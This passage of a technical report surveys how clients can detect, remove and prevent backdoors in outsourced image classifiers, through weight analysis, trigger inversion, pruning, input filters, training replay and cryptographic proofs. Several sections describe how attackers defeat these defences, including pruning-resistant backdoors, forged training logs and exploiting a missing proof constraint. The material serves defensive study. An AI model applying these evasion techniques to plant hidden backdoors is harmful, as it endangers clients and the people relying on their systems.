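Comparing the weights of different models directly is harder because neurons have no fixed order. Two neurons in the same layer can swap places, along with their connections, without changing the network's answers, so the same kind of backdoor may appear in different positions in two models. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes this problem but discards each weight's position.

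The table shows the effect of sorting. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Images | Type of network | AUC, unsorted | AUC, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional | 0.54 | 0.87 |
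| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| German traffic signs | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI street scenes | Convolutional | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI street scenes | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The models in the first three rows started from random weights, so their neurons were in unrelated positions and sorting helped. The street-scene models started from the same kind of public pretrained networks. Their neurons were probably still aligned, which would explain why sorting hurt overall. The results for the first three rows come from repeated tests on a tenth of 250 models each, so small differences mean little.

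### What each method asks of the client

Weight analysis takes very little computing once the detector exists, but building the detector may take much more. According to Reese and colleagues, even the simpler image models in TrojAI took 5 to 10 hours each to train on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, training 288 models, the number in a later image-classification round, would take roughly 1,400 to 2,900 hours, far more than the single training run that the client outsourced. In one experiment on small pictures of clothing, a detector trained on only 20 models reached an AUC above 0.95, but those models had only three to five layers. A client might be able to use TrojAI's public models instead of training its own set if its network is similar enough to them.

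Trigger inversion needs no collection of other models, but the client has to repeat a long search for each delivered model. The search produces a candidate trigger that the client can paste onto fresh images and show to the trainer. A weight detector gives only a probability, which would be weak evidence in a dispute. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis to screen models quickly and trigger inversion to check the suspicious ones. This saves time when there are many models to check, but a backdoored model that passes the screening is never checked with trigger inversion.

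### How TrojAI tested the detectors

TrojAI began work in 2020. Its test team, which included NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models covered images, text, malware detection and other tasks. For each task, the team usually divided the models into a public training set, a hidden test set and a second hidden holdout set to check for overfitting.

Research teams sent in their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran them on its own computers without internet access and returned the scores. The teams never saw the hidden models, so they could not inspect them by hand or adjust a detector to a particular one. In later rounds they also received fewer models for training their detectors, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, because a real buyer would have few.

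The early image models classified artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs. Their triggers included coloured polygons and filters that changed the colours of the whole image. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and a model could have up to four. The object-detection rounds added backdoors that made a model delete or move the box around an object, or add a box where there was no object.

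At first, the main score was cross-entropy. If a detector assigns probability p to a model having a backdoor, its penalty is −ln p when the model has one and −ln(1 − p) when it does not. Answering 0.5 every time gives an average of 0.69, and the target in the early rounds was half that. Confident mistakes incur severe penalties. In the August 2020 round, one team's detector had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but its cross-entropy was 6.19, about nine times that of always answering 0.5. Teams learned to avoid probabilities near 0 and 1, and the programme later made AUC the main score.

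### Results for images

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in each image round, and for a linear form of weight analysis in the rounds where they tested it.

| Round | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Linear weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classification, August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | – |
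| Image classification, December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | – |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

Different teams reported the last two columns, so small differences between them mean little, but the gap in the February 2023 round is large. Another form of weight analysis reached an AUC of 0.75 in that round, better than the linear one but still well below trigger inversion. The August 2022 round used two network designs and one dataset, which suited detectors trained on examples of other models. The 2023 round mixed datasets and designs, so the clean models differed more from one another.

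ODSCAN, a method built for object detectors, performed best in the 2023 round. An object detector considers many possible boxes in each picture, and a trigger may affect any of them, so older methods took about 50 hours per model. The programme allowed 10 minutes, and ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds. It starts with all the boxes, keeps those whose scores move most towards the attacker's category, and restricts the patch to a polygon.

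Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as models grew larger. Results varied widely between versions, though. In February 2021, the weakest of three teams had an AUC of 0.61 and the strongest 0.93, so a client cannot assume that a given program that searches for triggers will perform as well as the best ones.

Weight analysis was weaker on large models even when the dataset and trigger stayed the same, because many tiny changes to the weights can add up to one backdoor. A larger network also produces more measurements, so the detector needs more example models to learn which measurements matter. The task matters too, because an easy one leaves more of the network's capacity free for a backdoor than a hard one does. Weight analysis is therefore at a disadvantage when a large modern network sorts signs into only a few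 categories.

### What a detector's score means for one delivery

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are, which a detector's AUC does not measure. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round where half the models have backdoors, 90% of the flagged models really have one. If only one in 1,000 delivered models has a backdoor, fewer than 1% of the flagged models do, so the client would need further evidence before accusing a trainer. A negative result does not rule out a backdoor either, because this detector misses one backdoored model in ten.

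### Detectors that learn one kind of test

A detector can do well on one set of models by learning features that other models do not share. The TrojAI test team tested this by running detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's February 2021 detectors still worked well on the August 2020 models and reasonably well on the December ones, so later detectors could work better across rounds.

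The test team also compared scores on the public and hidden models of the February 2021 round. Some early entries did very well on the public models but poorly on both hidden sets, which suggests they had overfitted. A later entry from the same team did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones. Scores on the test set were not noticeably better than those on the holdout set, so the teams had probably not tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated entries.

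The hidden models still came from the same process as the public ones. The test team estimated that the settings it could vary in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it analysed about 300 of them. A malicious trainer can also choose a backdoor outside that range. The TrojAI scores are therefore better evidence of how detectors perform on backdoors like those in the competition than on a new attack by someone who knows how the detectors work.

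### Natural trojans and false alarms

Trigger inversion can also raise false alarms by detecting natural trojans, which are shortcuts that models learn without any tampering. Sometimes this happens because two categories look alike. For example, a 30 km/h sign differs from an 80 km/h sign in only one digit, so a small patch over that digit can make an untampered model misclassify one as the other.

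Ex-Ray, another method from Purdue, tries to separate such cases from planted triggers. Suppose a search has found a patch that turns 30 km/h signs into 80 km/h signs. Ex-Ray runs clean pictures of both signs through the network and looks for the smallest group of neurons whose values, when swapped between the pictures, also swap the network's answers. It then does the same for 30 km/h signs with and without the patch. If the two groups of neurons largely overlap, the patch works through the ordinary difference between the signs and is probably natural. If the patch relies on other neurons, the client has more reason to suspect a backdoor.

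Reese and colleagues report that adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS, another search method, by between 17% and 41%. But an attacker could choose a trigger that resembles a natural difference, such as a mark that completes part of a digit, and Ex-Ray might then classify the backdoor as harmless.

False alarms were a serious problem throughout TrojAI, even though the test team tried to reduce them. Unintended errors and natural weaknesses can look like backdoors, so the team kept only highly accurate models and trained them to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable. Commercial suppliers may do neither, so a detector could produce more false alarms on their models than it did in the competition.

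### Weak and narrow backdoors

Many backdoor detectors judge a patch by how often it changes the model's answer. In object detection, even models without a backdoor can have patches that work more than half the time. A planted backdoor may respond only to one exact pattern, and the search often recovers an imperfect copy that works 50% to 70% of the time. Because the two ranges overlap, ODSCAN also considers how confident the model is about each changed box. If the attacker's exact trigger worked only 60% of the time, it would probably be even harder to distinguish from a natural weakness. TrojAI studied backdoors with low success rates in language models, and the results may not carry over to images.

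A backdoor can also be hard to find because it affects few images. The Indiana team compared the distribution of examples that a backdoored model has in effect learned with the ordinary one. The distance d between them is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If B is the set of images on which the attacker wants the trigger to work, then under a mild condition

d ≤ β·Pr(B)/Z

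Here β is the weight the attacker's training gives to triggered copies relative to the original images, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If triggered images never occur naturally, Z equals 1 + β·Pr(B) and d exactly equals the right-hand side. With β = 1, a trigger that works on every image gives a distance of 0.5. If stop signs make up 5% of the images, a trigger that works only on them gives a distance of about 0.05.

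The theory therefore predicts that a backdoor aimed at one kind of sign is harder to detect than one that works on everything. The need to work outdoors makes a backdoor easier to detect, because a sticker has to activate it from different angles and in different light, which increases Pr(B).

### Cutting out the neurons that clean images do not use

A client that suspects a backdoor but wants to keep the model can try to repair it. Fine-Pruning, an early method introduced by Liu and colleagues in 2018, targets the trigger neurons, which stay inactive on ordinary images. The client runs its validation images through the network, records the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. It stops when accuracy falls below its chosen limit.

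Liu and colleagues saw three phases of pruning. The first neurons removed were ones that neither clean nor triggered images activated. The next were neurons that only the trigger activated, and removing them disabled the backdoor without harming accuracy. After that, pruning removed neurons the network needed, and accuracy began to fall. The attack success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone. The client cannot see that drop without the trigger, so it has to keep pruning until accuracy suffers.

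Pruning that reduced accuracy by no more than about 4% cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition model and from 77% to 13% for a speech model, but only from 98% to 35% for a road-sign model.

Liu and colleagues then designed an attack that defeats pruning by making the same neurons handle both clean and triggered images. The client cannot remove these neurons without harming performance on the main task. Further training on clean images offers some protection against this attack because it adjusts the neurons that those images activate. Used alone, it may leave backdoor neurons unchanged if clean images do not activate them, since a neuron that outputs zero usually receives no adjustment. Fine-Pruning therefore removes inactive neurons first and then trains the rest on clean images. In the best case, this reduced the attack success rate to 0% with a loss of only 0.4%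 in clean accuracy.

### Later methods of repair

A client that has found a candidate trigger can repair the model by pasting the trigger onto clean images, keeping the correct labels, and training the model on them so that it learns to ignore the trigger. This can directly remove a trigger that the search recovered well. But a TrojAI model could have up to four triggers, and removing one may not affect the others.

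SEAM, developed by a team that included Indiana University researchers, can remove a backdoor without the client having to identify its trigger. It first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so that the model forgets both its ordinary task and the backdoor. It then restores only the ordinary task by training on a small set of correctly labelled images without the trigger. If any of the client's images do contain the trigger, the repair could teach the model the backdoor again.

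TrojAI scored repairs by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

A perfect repair scores 1. If accuracy in the 2018 road-sign experiment fell from 85% to 81%, pruning alone would score about 0.61 (0.64 × 0.95), because it removed 64% of the attack's success and kept 95% of the accuracy. For a clean model, the attack-removal factor counts as 1, so the score depends only on how much accuracy the repair preserves.

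### Filtering images while the model runs

The client can also check each incoming picture rather than the weights. STRIP blends the picture with several clean ones and compares the model's predictions for the blends. These predictions usually vary for an ordinary picture. A strong trigger may survive the blending and produce the same prediction every time, so STRIP flags pictures whose predictions vary too little. The method should work less well if the trigger affects only one kind of sign, since blending can obscure the sign as well as the trigger.

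Other filters change the picture before it reaches the model. One TrojAI team blurred images or removed their fine detail to disrupt triggers made of sharp patterns. Blurring had also weakened the faint checkerboard in the poisoning experiments, until the attackers used a coarser pattern. A large sticker in one colour would probably survive blurring too, and a blur strong enough to hide it could make distant signs unreadable.

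In the June 2024 repair round, SRI International tested PSMA, a filter it had trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. For each new image, PSMA compares the model's internal values with those for up to 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious images, and the other corrects the internal values so that the model can still answer.

| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
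|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pruning of weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting values | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 elsewhere in their report. Both figures are far better than the result for simple pruning, which did the most damage to models that had no backdoor.

PSMA had the advantage of training on backdoored models similar to those in the test. It also depends on good reference images. In a separate experiment, attacks on the corrected models succeeded 18% of the time with reference images from the same kind of scene and 29% of the time with images from elsewhere. Replacing five of the 300 reference images with poisoned ones during use raised the success rate to 26%. Clients would therefore do best to photograph the reference images themselves.

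In a car, it matters whether a filter corrects an answer or rejects the picture. If the filter rejects a picture of a marked stop sign, the car won't mistake the sign for a speed limit, but it will still miss the instruction to stop, which may be enough for the attacker. The driving system would have to slow the car whenever the filter rejects a sign, including when it wrongly rejects an unmarked one. The filter also has to run on every frame without delaying the braking system, which rules out the slowest methods.

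### Why removal is still uncertain

Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem, though the best results in their report come close in particular tests. For example, FeatureRE reduced the attack success rate to 0.26% while keeping clean accuracy. But researchers could calculate that figure only because they had planted the backdoors and had the triggers. A client has no trigger to test with, so it can measure how much a repair has reduced accuracy but not how much of the backdoor remains.

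Repair makes most sense for a model that would be very expensive to replace. A road-sign classifier is relatively cheap to train, so a client that finds strong evidence of a backdoor would usually do better to reject the model and order a new one from another trainer. Repairing every delivered model as a precaution is harder to justify, because a clean model has no backdoor to remove and repair may reduce its accuracy.

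## Re-running parts of the training to catch deviations

Besides inspecting a delivered model for anything suspicious, a client can check whether the trainer carried out the agreed training. The client has someone rerun parts of the training and compares the results, a method researchers call replay. This doesn't require guessing the trigger, because adding false labels, editing weights by hand and selecting batches all depart from the agreed procedure.

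Training can be re-run only if the procedure is detailed enough for someone else to repeat. The client has to specify the images, the architecture, the starting weights, the settings and the number of steps, or get these details from the trainer if it hired the trainer to choose them.

### Sending the same work to several providers

Jia and colleagues designed a method called Replicate Training To Detect, or RTTD, for clients that have little computing power of their own but can buy it from several cloud providers. It works as follows:

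1. The client divides the training into sub-runs of k steps each and sends the first one to its trainer, together with the starting weights.
2. After each sub-run, the client downloads the new weights and sends out the next one.
3. For some sub-runs, picked at random, the client also sends the same weights and instructions to other providers.
4. The client measures how much the returned models differ and uses a statistical test to decide whether the trainer's model belongs with the honest ones.

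Honest providers return slightly different models because they process the images in different random orders and use different hardware. Short sub-runs give these differences less time to grow. With k = 1, almost the only differences left would be small ones caused by hardware and software. But shorter sub-runs require more uploads and downloads, and some providers may refuse very short jobs.

### Measuring how much two models differ

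The simplest measure of deviation is the distance between two sets of weights. It is easy to compute, but a malicious trainer can keep it small by lowering the learning rate, and two networks with similar weights can still behave differently.

RTTD therefore normally uses Zest, which compares the models' behaviour. The client takes reference images, hides random parts of each one and records the model's answers. For each image, it fits a simple linear formula that estimates how much each part contributes to the answer. The numbers in these formulas together form the model's signature, and the distance between two signatures serves as the distance between the models. The client only has to run the models, which takes much less computing than training them.

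### Finding the honest group

Suppose 16 providers return models and the client assumes that at least eight are honest. Of the 120 pairs of models, at least 28 then contain two honest models. The client doesn't know which pairs those are, so it measures the distance between the models in each pair, sorts the 120 distances, and looks for the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance. These should come from honest pairs, since honest models differ only by chance, while different backdoors change a model in different ways.

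An honest trainer's model should be equally close to the other seven honest models, so the client looks among the trainer's 15 distances for seven that could come from the same distribution as the 28. It compares the two groups with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the probability of a gap this large arising by chance is below 0.01, the client treats the trainer as malicious.

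### Results on image classifiers

Jia and colleagues tested RTTD on CIFAR-10, the German traffic-sign dataset and ImageNet, using convolutional networks. Eight of the 16 simulated providers were malicious, and each of the eight planted its own backdoor: three used versions of BadNets, two used the Wasserstein attack, and one each used WaNet, BppAttack and Adaptive Blend. In most tests, the repeated sub-run lasted five epochs and began halfway through training.

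Across 15 experiments, RTTD correctly classified 239 of 240 providers, or 99.6%. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of malicious providers identified, but the detailed results show that it covers both honest and malicious providers. RTTD caught all 120 malicious ones. Its one mistake was to flag an honest provider early in training, when honest models differ more. A stricter threshold of 0.001 would have avoided the mistake, but the researchers worked that out after seeing the result.

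Some of the backdoors were weak because Jia and colleagues adjusted the attacks to keep ordinary accuracy close to that of clean models. Their weakness made little difference to detection. Models with a Wasserstein backdoor were still clearly distinguishable from clean ones even when the attack worked no better than chance.

The learning rate mattered more. When it was ten times higher on CIFAR-10, honest models drifted so far apart that RTTD could no longer find their group. The client chooses the learning rate, though, and would have little reason to use the higher one except at the start of training, because it also made the model less accurate in that experiment.

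### How many honest providers the client needs

RTTD assumes that providers do not collude and that malicious ones plant different backdoors. An intruder with access to several providers, or an infected library that they all install, could break this assumption. The client also has to give its training images to every provider, which a vehicle developer may not want to do with its driving recordings.

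The test needed about six honest providers to be right more than 95% of the time, whether the total was eight or 22. With only five providers, there were too few distances for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Jia and colleagues replaced it with the median absolute deviation, the measure Neural Cleanse uses to find outliers, and got every verdict right. But they chose the threshold to fit those results and do not claim it would work elsewhere.

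With three providers, two of them honest, there is only one honest pair, so there is no group to find. Jia and colleagues got around this by sending the same job to each provider five times, which gave 15 models. They assumed the malicious provider would return the same backdoored model each time. RTTD still detected it, because ten of the 15 models were honest. If malicious providers using the same backdoor match or outnumber the honest ones, the client could mistake their agreement for honesty.

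### Attackers who know about the test

A malicious trainer that knows about RTTD can try to make its model pass as honestly trained. Jia and colleagues gave their attacker unlimited computing power and, in some tests, the exact reference images. The attacker trained a clean model alongside the backdoored one and adjusted the backdoored model to match the clean model's outputs on partly hidden images. This reduced the Zest distance, but never to the level found between two honestly trained models. Knowing the reference images helped the attacker very little.

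*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more successful attack. At each step, the attacker adds a small push towards a chosen wrong answer, as large as the verification method allows. Against an approximation of RTTD with seven providers, the attack changed 64% of the chosen answers. The test used a language model, for which Zest was not designed, and the attack had no trigger. The result therefore doesn't show that RTTD fails on image classifiers, but it does show that an attacker could try more than the two adaptive attacks in the original paper.

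### The chance of checking an altered sub-run

A client saves money by checking only some sub-runs, so an altered one may escape. If the client checks each sub-run with probability c and the trainer alters a of them, the chance that the client checks at least one altered sub-run is

1 − (1 − c)ᵃ

The table uses c = 0.1. The middle column shows the values if the client recognises every alteration it checks, and the last column shows the values if it recognises half of them.

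| Altered sub-runs | Caught if the client recognises all | Caught if the client recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 22 | 90% | 68% |
| 45 | 99% | 90% |

The CIFAR-10 training in Jia and colleagues' cost estimate had 45 sub-runs. If a trainer added poisoned images to about half of them, there would be a 90% chance that at least one poisoned sub-run was checked.

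If two extra providers repeat each checked sub-run, the computing cost rises by about 0.1 × 2, or 20%. But RTTD, as tested, needs more copies. Using eight providers, six of them honest, would raise the cost by 70%. Three providers that each run the job five times would run 14 extra copies of each checked sub-run, raising the cost by 140%. These figures exclude the cost of comparing the models.

The first row of the table matters most for hand-edited weights, because a trainer can make the edit in a single sub-run. Jia and colleagues argue that a network tends to lose a backdoor during later honest training, and they confirmed this for backdoors planted only at the very beginning. A hand-edited backdoor may last longer, since retraining only slightly weakened those Hong and colleagues planted. The trainer could also wait until near the end to make the edit, although it may not know how many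 sub-runs the client has planned. The client can guard against a late edit with little extra computation by always checking the last sub-run.

### Proof-of-Learning and forged logs

RTTD compares several new copies of the same work, whereas Proof-of-Learning, which Jia and six other researchers introduced in 2021, uses a log kept by the trainer. The trainer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records which images it used between them. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps that follow, and measures how far its weights are from the next logged checkpoint. The method needs only one honest verifier, which has to repeat only a small part of the training.

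Later work broke this scheme. According to Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, attackers can construct logs that pass the check with less computation than honest training requires. Su and colleagues trace one weakness to the distance the verifier allows between its own weights and the trainer's. Longer intervals require a larger allowance, which leaves more room for an attacker. They cite *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), a paper on this problem by the original team and one new member.

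Su and colleagues measured the effect by running their own attack against an approximation of Proof-of-Learning. They trained ResNet-152, a large convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tried to change its answers on 100 images. The attack succeeded on 60% of the images when the verifier repeated one training step at a time, and on all of them when it repeated ten or more at a time. The researchers had chosen images that the honest model only just classified correctly, which made them easy targets.

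In a related experiment, Su and colleagues changed ResNet-152's answers on all ten images they had chosen, and the model's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

### Why honest processors get different results

The verifier needs an allowance because two honest processors can get different results from the same calculation. A processor stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of the operations matters. With three significant digits, for example,

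(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of small units, and different processor models combine the parts in different orders, which changes how the results are rounded. Each difference is tiny, but it changes the weights, and those weights affect every later step. A client that demanded identical weights would therefore reject honest trainers.

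One remedy is to control the rounding. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh proposed in 2024 that the trainer record its rounding decisions so that a verifier can reproduce them exactly. Su and colleagues calculated that, for a language model, this would add 4.75 times as much computing as their own method and require more than 1,100 times as much storage. The other remedy is to measure how much the results of honest training vary and accept only differences within that range.

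### Comparing gradients instead of weights

Su and colleagues' method, OVIG, takes the second approach. It compares gradients, which show how much each weight would change in response to a given batch of images. A small shift in the weights can change the gradients a lot if the model is sensitive to it, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a deviation.

Before training, the client or someone it appoints trains honestly for a short time, repeats the steps on different processors and records how much the gradients differ. The differences vary from weight to weight, so OVIG sets a separate limit at each of 23 points in their distribution, such as the median and the 90th percentile. A single limit on the total could miss a large deviation in a few weights. OVIG then triples the limits as a safety margin.

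The trainer saves a checkpoint every s steps and, after finishing, publishes a hash that commits it to all of them. A random draw selects the intervals to check only after the hash is published. Each committee member repeats the selected intervals and computes the gradients on the same images at both their own final weights and the trainer's. The trainer fails if a majority of members find a difference that exceeds any one of the limits.

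Across ten types of graphics processor, the original limits wrongly rejected at most 0.2% of honest ResNet-152 training steps. The tripled limits caught every attack on that network in which the trainer skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old update, lowered the numerical precision or altered part of the images. The attack that had defeated Proof-of-Learning never succeeded against OVIG, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. None of these tests used a backdoor with a trigger, so OVIG's performance against one remains to be shown.

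OVIG requires about 14% more computation, but Su and colleagues measured this on a language model with four billion parameters, of which they trained only a small part. They also assumed that five committee members check 5% of a million-step run, which is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps. A trainer that alters one interval therefore has a 95% chance of escaping detection.

To discourage cheating despite those odds, the trainer pays a deposit that it loses if a check fails. Let p be the chance of detection, f the chance of wrongly failing an honest trainer and V the value of a successful attack to the trainer. If the saved training costs and the trainer's fee are small by comparison, the deposit must exceed roughly

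(1 − p)V / (p − f)

With p = 5% and f = 0.5%, a backdoor worth $1 million to the trainer would require a deposit of about $21 million. Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of about $493 for their example job. That might deter a trainer that wants to save on computing, but not one that wants to sabotage a vehicle.

### Checking which data the trainer used

Some methods check the training data without repeating any training steps. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed one in 2023 that uses the fact that a network briefly fits the examples it has just seen more closely than others. A verifier can test saved checkpoints for this effect to look for evidence that the trainer used the agreed examples in the agreed order.

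Such a statistical check is weak at detecting backdoors because a trainer can use all the agreed data and add poisoned examples. Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that it cannot reliably detect added data. Their own system records every training step. Each record contains hashes of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after the step. The optimiser is the part of the training program that turns gradients into weight changes. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so removing or replacing a step later would break the chain.

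A random number determines whether the system repeats a step after recording it. In the main tests, the system repeated 1% of steps. The repeats run on the trainer's own machine, and the outside verifier only checks the signed records. A client with a single ordinary processor can therefore do the verification, and the trainer does not have to reveal its procedure.

The system computes the fingerprint of the weights by multiplying them by a fixed set of vectors. Liu and Sharma prove that a change with no effect on the fingerprint must be spread over many weights, which makes it easier to find when the system repeats a step and compares a randomly chosen weight. They also tried to change a finished model while keeping its fingerprint the same, but could not meaningfully change its answers without being caught.

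Liu and Sharma tested the system only on language models, with 100 million to two billion parameters. In the largest training runs, it added up to 19% to training time and 11% to memory use. Its detection rates for added, removed and replaced text closely matched the theory. An image classifier could use the same kind of record, but these figures do not show how much time and memory it would add or how many altered images it would catch.

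The trainer controls the machine that runs the checks and could try to fake them. The practical version therefore keeps its signing keys inside a program that is deliberately hard to read. It assumes that the trainer cannot extract the keys or alter the program, though a skilled attacker might. Liu and Sharma's security proofs instead assume a cryptographic proof that the checking program ran correctly, which takes more computing.

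### Repeating segments of a small model's training

Nguyen and colleagues designed the SciCheck system for scientists who check each other's models. The trainer records statistics about the gradients at every step and commits to a set of checkpoints after each epoch. The verifier then examines this record.

The client can train its own reference model and compare its training statistics with those in the trainer's record. The trainer can defeat this comparison by copying statistics from honest training. When Nguyen and colleagues fabricated part of a training record this way, no detector they tried could distinguish it from an honest one much better than chance.

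The verifier then repeats ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each. If a segment starts at weights w, the trainer claims that it ends at w′ and the verifier's repetition ends at ŵ, the error is

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

An error of 0 means the results agree exactly, and an error of 1 means the trainer's result is off by as much as the segment should have changed the weights. The verifier repeats segments of its own training to measure the errors that occur without cheating, then accepts errors up to ten times the largest of these.

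Nguyen and colleagues tested three small networks, each with at most about 500,000 parameters, including a convolutional network that distinguished cats from dogs. SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted at least 10% of the labels or other training data. For the convolutional network, however, rounding differences raised the allowance to 0.84 in one case, and the full system rejected 4.4% of honest runs.

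Such a large allowance might let a subtle backdoor through. If 20 of 50,000 images were poisoned, a 50-step segment with batches of 128 would contain only two or three of them on average. Nguyen and colleagues did not test triggers or so few poisoned images, but they calculated a 1.5% to 12% chance, for their networks, of catching a trainer that plants a backdoor in one segment.

Two gaps in SciCheck's current design would also help an attacker. SciCheck does not require the segments to form one continuous run that ends at the delivered model, so a trainer could submit an honest record with a different model. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing hashes would fix this. If the verifier announces its choice of segments one epoch at a time, the trainer can cheat after the last announcement without risk of being caught. The verifier has to keep the choice secret until the trainer has committed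 to the whole run.

Checking one submission's segments took less than 1.5 seconds. But because the verifier trains a full reference model, the whole process took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again. A client with the resources to do this could train its own classifier instead of outsourcing the work.

### How the three systems compare

| | OVIG | Training Witnesses | SciCheck |
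|---|---|---|---|
| What the trainer records | Weights and optimiser state at the end of each interval | Hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights and optimiser state at every step | Gradient statistics, checkpoints and the order of the data |
| Who repeats the steps | A committee | A program on the trainer's machine | The verifier |
| Models tested | ResNet-152, two language models and an image generator | Language models | Three small networks, one of them convolutional |
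| Added cost | About 14% more computing, for a language model | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory, for a language model | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of training again |
| Main assumptions | Most committee members are honest, and the deposit deters cheating | The trainer cannot tamper with the checking program | The verifier is honest, and the trainer cannot predict which segments it will check |

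OVIG has the most relevant evidence for image classifiers because it is the only one of the three tested on a large convolutional network. Training Witnesses requires the least of the client, but the client has to trust software on a machine that the suspected attacker controls. OVIG avoids that problem by using outside verifiers, but they need access to the training data, and Su and colleagues leave protecting that data to future work.

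### Poison in the agreed data

Replay cannot reveal a backdoor that the agreed training produces. If a data seller has poisoned the client's images, every honest provider trains on the same poisoned images and returns a model with the same backdoor. The models are close together and the gradients match, so the provider rightly passes the check.

The same applies to the starting weights. In some of Jia and colleagues' experiments, the model already had a backdoor before the repeated sub-run began. RTTD correctly cleared the providers that had trained it honestly, but did not flag the backdoor. A client that starts from a downloaded network therefore has to examine that network separately. The client also has to control the random numbers used in training, because a malicious trainer could otherwise rig them.

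## Cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

A client that relies on replay needs someone to repeat part of the training, and has to accept results that match only approximately, because processors round differently even when the trainer is honest. A cryptographic proof of training avoids both problems. The trainer runs the agreed training and produces a short file, the proof, which the client can check without repeating any steps. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. Attested hardware takes less. The trainer runs the job on a chip that signs a statement about the code it is running.

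### Committing to the images and starting weights

The trainer first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from its input data, so that it cannot change the data later. One common type is a Merkle tree. The trainer hashes every image together with its label, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To show later that an image belongs to the collection, the trainer supplies the image and the neighbouring hashes on the way up to the root. For 6,889 road-sign images, that takes 13 hashes.

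A design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, combines three such codes into one:

commitment = Hash(Hash(training procedure) ‖ root of the images ‖ root of the starting weights)

The sign ‖ means the codes are joined end to end. A client that supplied the images can check their root by computing it itself. If the client also chose the random numbers used to generate the starting weights, it can check those weights the same way, and the trainer cannot rig the numbers.

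### Proving one update of a single weight

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and predicts w·x from the input x. The correct answer is y, the loss is ½(w·x − y)² and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of gradient descent then consists of four calculations:

- prediction: p = w·x
- error: e = p − y
- gradient: g = e·x
- new weight: 10·w′ = 10·w − g

The last line is multiplied by ten to avoid decimals. With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 11, the prediction is 6, the error is −5 and the gradient is −10. The new weight is 4, which gives a new prediction of 8, closer to 11.

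Each line is a constraint, an equation that the numbers must satisfy. The trainer has already committed to x, y and w, and now commits to w′. It then proves that it knows values of p, e and g for which all four equations hold. If it claimed that w′ was 5, the last equation would become 50 = 40, which is false. If it used a false label, such as y = 21, the equations could still hold, but the label would not match the committed data. Editing the weight between two updates would also fail, because each update must start from the weight the previous one produced.

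The same equations apply to a whole network, with tables of numbers in place of single numbers. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime, so the trainer must scale up and round every value. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) multiplies values by 2¹⁶ and stores them as 32-bit integers.

A ReLU neuron needs extra work because "output the input if it is positive, and zero otherwise" is neither addition nor multiplication. In zkDL, the trainer supplies two more values for each input z: its size m, and a bit s that is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one. The constraints are

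z = m·(2s − 1) and output = m·s

For z = 9, m is 9 and s is 1, so the output is 9. For z = −9, s is 0, so the output is 0.

The proof must also establish that s is 0 or 1. Without that check, a trainer could choose s = 5 and m = 1. The first equation would still give z = 9, but the neuron's output would be 5. One missing constraint can therefore let a trainer alter the network's calculations and still produce a proof that passes.

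### Checking a long sum without adding it up

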